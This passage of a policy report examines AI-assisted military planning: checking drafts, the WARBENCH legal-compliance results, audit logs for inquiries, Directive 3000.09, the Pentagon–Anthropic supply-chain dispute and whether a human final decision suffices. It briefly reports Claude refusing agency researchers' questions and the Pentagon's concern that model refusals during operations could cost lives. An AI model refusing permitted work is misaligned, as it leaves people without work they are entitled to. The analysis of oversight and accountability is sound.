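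Labels can influence people too. In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the researchers described the source of the advice as well tested, and 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. Trusting the label is sensible if it is true, but the same behaviour spreads mistakes when the software attaches a high confidence score to a wrong answer.

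Linking each statement to its source is consistent with the finding about independent checks, although no trial has measured the effect of such links on a planning staff. Their main value is that they make checking faster. If a link cuts each check from three minutes to one, reviewers can check all 200 facts in 3 hours and 20 minutes instead of ten hours. Links don't help reviewers notice an omitted task or detect that a source report is false. For the few facts on which the plan depends, the staff also needs a second source, such as an engineer who has looked at the runway.

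The evidence for named validators is weaker. Captains in the Fort Polk brigade recommend them, but the brigade did not compare orders with and without them. The reasoning is plausible, because when several people could check a table, each may assume that someone else has done it. Naming a validator helps only if that person has the time and knowledge to do the work, so having an intelligence officer sign for the fuel annex adds little.

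The captains also advise rehearsing without the tool, but no trial has tested this practice either. It prepares the staff for a network failure but does not help them find mistakes in the current draft.

*WARBENCH* offers some evidence for automated checks. When the five models with a reasoning mode used it before answering, their legal compliance rose by an average of 3.8 percentage points. The paper suggests telling a model to list three legal limits before it recommends anything. *WARBENCH* also tested models as legal reviewers on 27 cases. With a checklist from military lawyers, the models agreed with human experts 89 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent when they used their own judgement, and they wrongly flagged 6 per cent of lawful decisions instead of 20 per cent. The sample is small, but the results favour giving an automated reviewer specific questions over asking it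 whether a plan looks lawful.

A staff can use an exercise to test how well its reviewers find errors. An instructor adds 20 known errors to a draft, including a few missing tasks and false assumptions, and counts how many the reviewers find with ten hours, five hours and one hour. If they find 18 in ten hours but only eight in one, the commander can estimate how many more errors a faster order would contain. The instructor should keep a list of the planted errors and remove every one before anyone reuses the draft.

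## Legal rules, records and responsibility for a plan

A commander who signs an evacuation order answers for it, whoever wrote it. If a language model drafted its fuel annex and flights stop on the second day, a board of inquiry cannot question the model. The board has to work out what the commander knew, who checked the annex and where the figures came from. It can start with the signed documents. Planning software could provide much more evidence, or almost none, depending on what it saves.

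### Who approves and reviews a plan

The commander of a joint task force approves the task force's orders, while a combatant command's major plans go to the defence secretary. By law, the secretary issues written guidance for contingency plans with the president's approval, and the under secretary for policy, a civilian, helps review the plans. The Joint Staff also sends drafts to the services, other commands and civilian agencies for comment. Since the reforms that followed the Iraq plan, civilian leaders have discussed high-priority plans several times while they are being written, in meetings called in-progress reviews.

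The Pentagon's law-of-war directive requires legal advisers to review plans and rules of engagement. For the evacuation, a lawyer might check whether the host government's consent covers armed guards and what soldiers may do if a crowd rushes the airport gate. Lawyers who join the team during mission analysis can rule out an unlawful option before anyone spends hours on it. If they see only the finished order, they can still ask for changes but will probably never hear about the options the team dropped.

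### From signed orders to live data

A plan kept in documents leaves a record of drafts with comments, briefing slides, legal opinions and a signed order. If the commander later changes the order, the staff issues a short amendment with its own date, called a fragmentary order. These records show what the commander approved more clearly than why, as the unlabelled Iraq slides demonstrate.

US federal records law covers recorded information in any form, so a database entry or an instruction to a chatbot can be an official record. The software still has to save it, and a linked plan that shows only current data can mislead an inquiry. Suppose the commander approves the evacuation at 9 am on 1 June, and the food officer orders the 19,200 rations the plan requires. At 2 pm the host government postpones the flights, and the plan now requires 27,520. An investigator who opens the plan a week later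 sees only the second figure, and the officer seems to have ordered 8,320 too few. A history of changes would show that the order was right when the officer placed it.

A live plan also makes it unclear what a signature covers. Even if the staff saves the approved version, it still has to decide which later changes need new approval. For example, the software could update a fuel total by itself, but a change to the date of the first flight would need the commander's consent. Somebody has to set that threshold carefully and in advance.

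Text from a language model is harder to reconstruct than a calculation, because asking the model again may produce a different answer, as it did in the nuclear benchmark by Jensen and colleagues. The supplier may also have replaced the model by the time anyone investigates. The staff therefore has to save the original output.

Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), a review of the limits on US military AI, calls for technical standards that specify which tasks need a log of inputs and outputs. It also wants high-risk recommendations to display their sources and confidence levels, and a register of changes to a model's safety settings. For a plan, a log that let someone reconstruct a decision would need at least the following:

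| What to save | What an inquiry could learn | Example from the evacuation |
|---|---|---|
| The whole plan at the moment of approval | What the commander agreed to | First flight on 2 June |
| Each later change, its time and its author | Whether units followed the approved version | First flight moved to 4 June |
| The source and age of each important fact | Whether the staff relied on old data | Runway report from the previous evening |
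| The model, its version and its settings | Whether a known fault affected the draft | An update installed overnight |
| The instructions and passages the model received | Why the draft left out a limit | The search missed a line in the medical annex |
| The original output and people's edits | Who introduced an error | An officer changed "tonnes" to "litres" |
| Discarded options and the reasons | What the commander never saw | Ships rejected because of a blocked beach |
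| Reviewers, their objections and the time they had | Whether the checks were serious | The lawyer had 15 minutes |

The Pentagon already requires part of this from software developers. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. Developers must treat AI-written code as unverified, remain fully accountable for it, and record the models, versions and significant datasets they used. The instruction covers the code of a planning tool but not the plans that a staff writes with it. Extending those requirements to operation orders would be a fairly small step, since the department has already worked out the wording.

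Even a complete log can show only that an officer opened the runway report for four seconds, not what the officer thought about it. Few outsiders will ever see a log kept on a secret network. After an explosion killed at least 165 people at a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, a US official said anonymously that the United States had very likely carried out the strike. Fudan University says that public evidence doesn't show that Maven or any AI model caused it. To settle the matter, investigators would need to know how old the target data was, whether software had affected the target's priority, and how carefully people had checked it.

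### Whether the autonomous weapons directive covers planning software

The best-known US rule on military autonomy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it requires testing and legal review. The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it does not cover software that drafts an order or compares courses of action.

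Targeting software is closer to the boundary of what the directive covers. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that point out possible targets to an operator or rank the ones the operator has chosen. The directive applies if a weapon contains such a function, but it is much less clear whether it applies when a separate program on a headquarters computer ranks the same targets and an officer then passes the list to a bomber crew.

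CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close this gap by treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That would still leave out most of the planning process. For example, a program that compares evacuation routes doesn't select targets, but its mistakes can also kill people.

On 5 June, President Donald Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The deadline passed on 3 September, and there is no public sign of a new version. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported in June that the existing text neither covers the use of AI in general nor sets specific tests for it. Tan (2026), who supports modest changes, points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people cannot agree on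 what the directive's term "autonomous weapons" means.

Congress has focused on the same directive. U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires the defence secretary to notify lawmakers of waivers of the directive's requirements. A planning tool outside the directive needs no waiver, so Congress would not learn of it this way. Another provision, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, is more relevant to headquarters software because it requires the Pentagon to set up a team to develop a common framework for assessing AI models, whatever their use.

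International talks also focus on weapons. In November 2026 more than 120 countries met in Geneva to negotiate on autonomous weapons. Nearly 100 wanted binding rules quickly, but the United States, Israel and Russia objected, and the talks need unanimous agreement. According to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), the countries gave themselves two more years to propose rules, which may be voluntary. Decision-support systems fit better under the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The State Department explicitly counts them as military AI capabilities. The declaration calls for testing, oversight and accountability but is not legally binding.

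### Principles, speed and testing

The Pentagon's responsible-AI principles are broad enough to cover planning tools. The department adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, turned them into six tenets in a 2021 memo, and published a plan for carrying them out in 2022. Alissa Czyz of the Government Accountability Office stresses that the tenets come from a memo, not a formal instruction.

Her office's October 2026 review surveyed officials from ten of the more than 300 AI projects under way at the Pentagon. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Four of the ten said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. Some projects were at an early stage, and ten are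 too few to show how common these problems are. The division that helps teach the tenets had permission to hire ten people in 2023, but only three of the posts were filled in February 2026. The Pentagon agreed to address the shortage but had not done so by 22 October.

Its leaders have meanwhile put more weight on speed. Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January 2026 launched an AI acceleration strategy with seven leading projects, including Agent Network. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that the memorandum gives the AI office its authority to enforce data sharing. It also set a target of making new commercial models available within 30 days of their public release, and required contracts for AI services to permit "any lawful use". Hegseth said in a speech that month that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

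A 30-day target makes testing harder. If a staff spends three weeks finding out which errors a model makes in fuel annexes, a successor may arrive nine days later and make different ones. The staff could keep using the older model until it had tested the new one, but the older model would be a weaker tool than the strategy calls for.

June's presidential memorandum requires testing, evaluation, validation and verification of AI systems. It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods, which may stay classified. The instruction on software development also requires teams to plan tests early and connect operational evaluations to the process that delivers updates, as ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* explains. Software also needs security approval before it can run on the department's networks. None of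 these published rules limits how many figures a planning tool may get wrong or how many tasks it may miss, so a tool could satisfy every security requirement and still write poor plans.

People disagree about whether the June memorandum tightened or loosened control. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a more careful attitude after a period in which technology firms faced relatively few restrictions. The privacy campaign group EPIC (2026) says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* that the memorandum pays only lip service to constitutional rights.

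Both readings have some support in the text. The memorandum asks for AI that people can monitor and correct, but it also cancels President Joe Biden's 2024 memorandum and its accompanying guidance. That guidance prohibited removing people from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" mattered for planning because it extended the prohibition to the advice given to the president. A policy statement in the fiscal 2025 defence act still supports human action in executing such a decision.

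The June memorandum also says that commanders remain accountable, in reference to its rules on free speech, surveillance and privacy. Their responsibility for a bad evacuation order comes instead from ordinary command authority, which no AI policy has changed.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Suppliers can set their own limits, as Anthropic did when it banned the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, accepts that the Pentagon makes military decisions and that companies should not interfere in particular operations, but argues that they may set a few general limits on what their products are used for. The Pentagon, which wanted access for any lawful purpose, replies that people could die if a model rejected requests during an operation.

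After talks broke down in February 2026, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, and the courts have reached different results on them:

- On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California found the designation under the first law "illegal and baseless". MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports her finding that the government was retaliating against criticism. She also found that Anthropic had no back door into models running on national security systems. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.
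- On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law turns on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

The appeals court relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The dissenting judge thought the second law required a hostile motive, as the first does.

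The Pentagon may therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but other federal agencies may still buy it. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials backed the request, arguing that no company can promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to such a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full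 court would probably agree to rehear the case.

Neither of the disputed uses is operational planning. A staff could have drafted the whole evacuation order with Claude without breaching either limit, but planners lost access to the model along with everyone else. Under the June memorandum, which addresses a different kind of loss, agencies must make sure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly change an AI system on which a mission depends.

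Other suppliers have accepted looser terms. Eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, have agreed to provide AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". Google's contract reportedly contains wording against mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without proper human control, but gives Google no veto over lawful decisions. On a classified network, a supplier may be unable to see whether the customer follows such wording.

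Supplier terms are an imprecise way to control planning because they deal in broad categories and don't cover details such as a port left out of a plan. But a contract that allows "any lawful use" adds no limits beyond those in law, and there are currently few legal rules on planning software.

### Whether a human decision at the end is enough

US commanders often answer concerns about military AI by saying that a person makes the final decision. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the war against Iran, wrote that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". A serious argument for this position is that commanders have always signed plans that other people wrote, and that one clearly responsible person is better than a dozen who each approved a part. The staff can also finish on time because nobody has to inspect every summary and calculation.

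Critics say the decision may be largely made before it reaches the commander. Drinkall distinguishes tools that clarify the situation from tools that suggest courses of action and so change the set of choices. He also describes a concern that when people and software share the work, nobody is clearly responsible for the result. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. According to Fudan University, human judgement matters only if people have enough information and time, real power to refuse, and a record that others can trace.

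The evacuation can test both views. Suppose an outdated record lists the landing beach as blocked by debris, although engineers have cleared it. The planning software therefore discards every option that uses ships and offers the commander three versions of the airlift. The lawyer finds the best one lawful, and the logistics officer confirms that there is enough fuel. The commander has plenty of time and could reject all three, but signs the plan. The runway closes at the end of day 4. The staff then discovers that the beach is clear and sends for the ships, but the ships arrive too late for 760 people.

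Every person in that chain made a real decision, and the final check would probably have caught an error in the airlift itself, such as a crew flying 13 hours, but it had little chance of catching a missing option. An experienced commander might have asked why there were no ships. That is a good habit, but a weak safeguard if it depends on one person remembering to ask. The example shows that final approval cannot make up for earlier mistakes, whether people or software did the planning. It doesn't show that software plans worse than people, because human planners could have believed the same outdated record.

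Reviewing everything earlier would not work either. If the software produced 60 intermediate results and an officer spent ten minutes on each, the review would take ten hours, and the ships might miss their last useful sailing time. A short list of discarded options would be much quicker to review. At half a minute per entry, an officer could read 12 entries in six minutes, see "ships: beach blocked" beside the date of an old report, and call the engineers.

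The effect of faster planning depends on how a headquarters uses the time it saves. If software cuts option-writing from ten hours to one, the staff can spend some of the other nine looking for what is missing. But if the commander expects the plan nine hours sooner, the people who might have noticed the missing ships have less time to do so. The January memorandum encourages the second use, and no published rule requires a headquarters to spend any of the saved time on checking.

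The law of war also supports oversight before the final decision, at least for attacks. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions puts the duty to verify a target on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so planners cannot leave it entirely to the person who approves the attack. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its law-of-war manual also requires feasible precautions in planning attacks. Janina Dill, an Oxford expert on international law, said that even an attacker who mistook the Minab school for part of the neighbouring base had to do everything feasible to check.

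The commander would remain responsible for the 760 people left behind, with or without a log. But an inquiry would be able to use the log to find the outdated beach report, the office that should have corrected it and the moment when the software dropped the ships. Without the log, it would find a lawful, consistent and properly signed order for an airlift, with no sign that anyone could have chosen differently.
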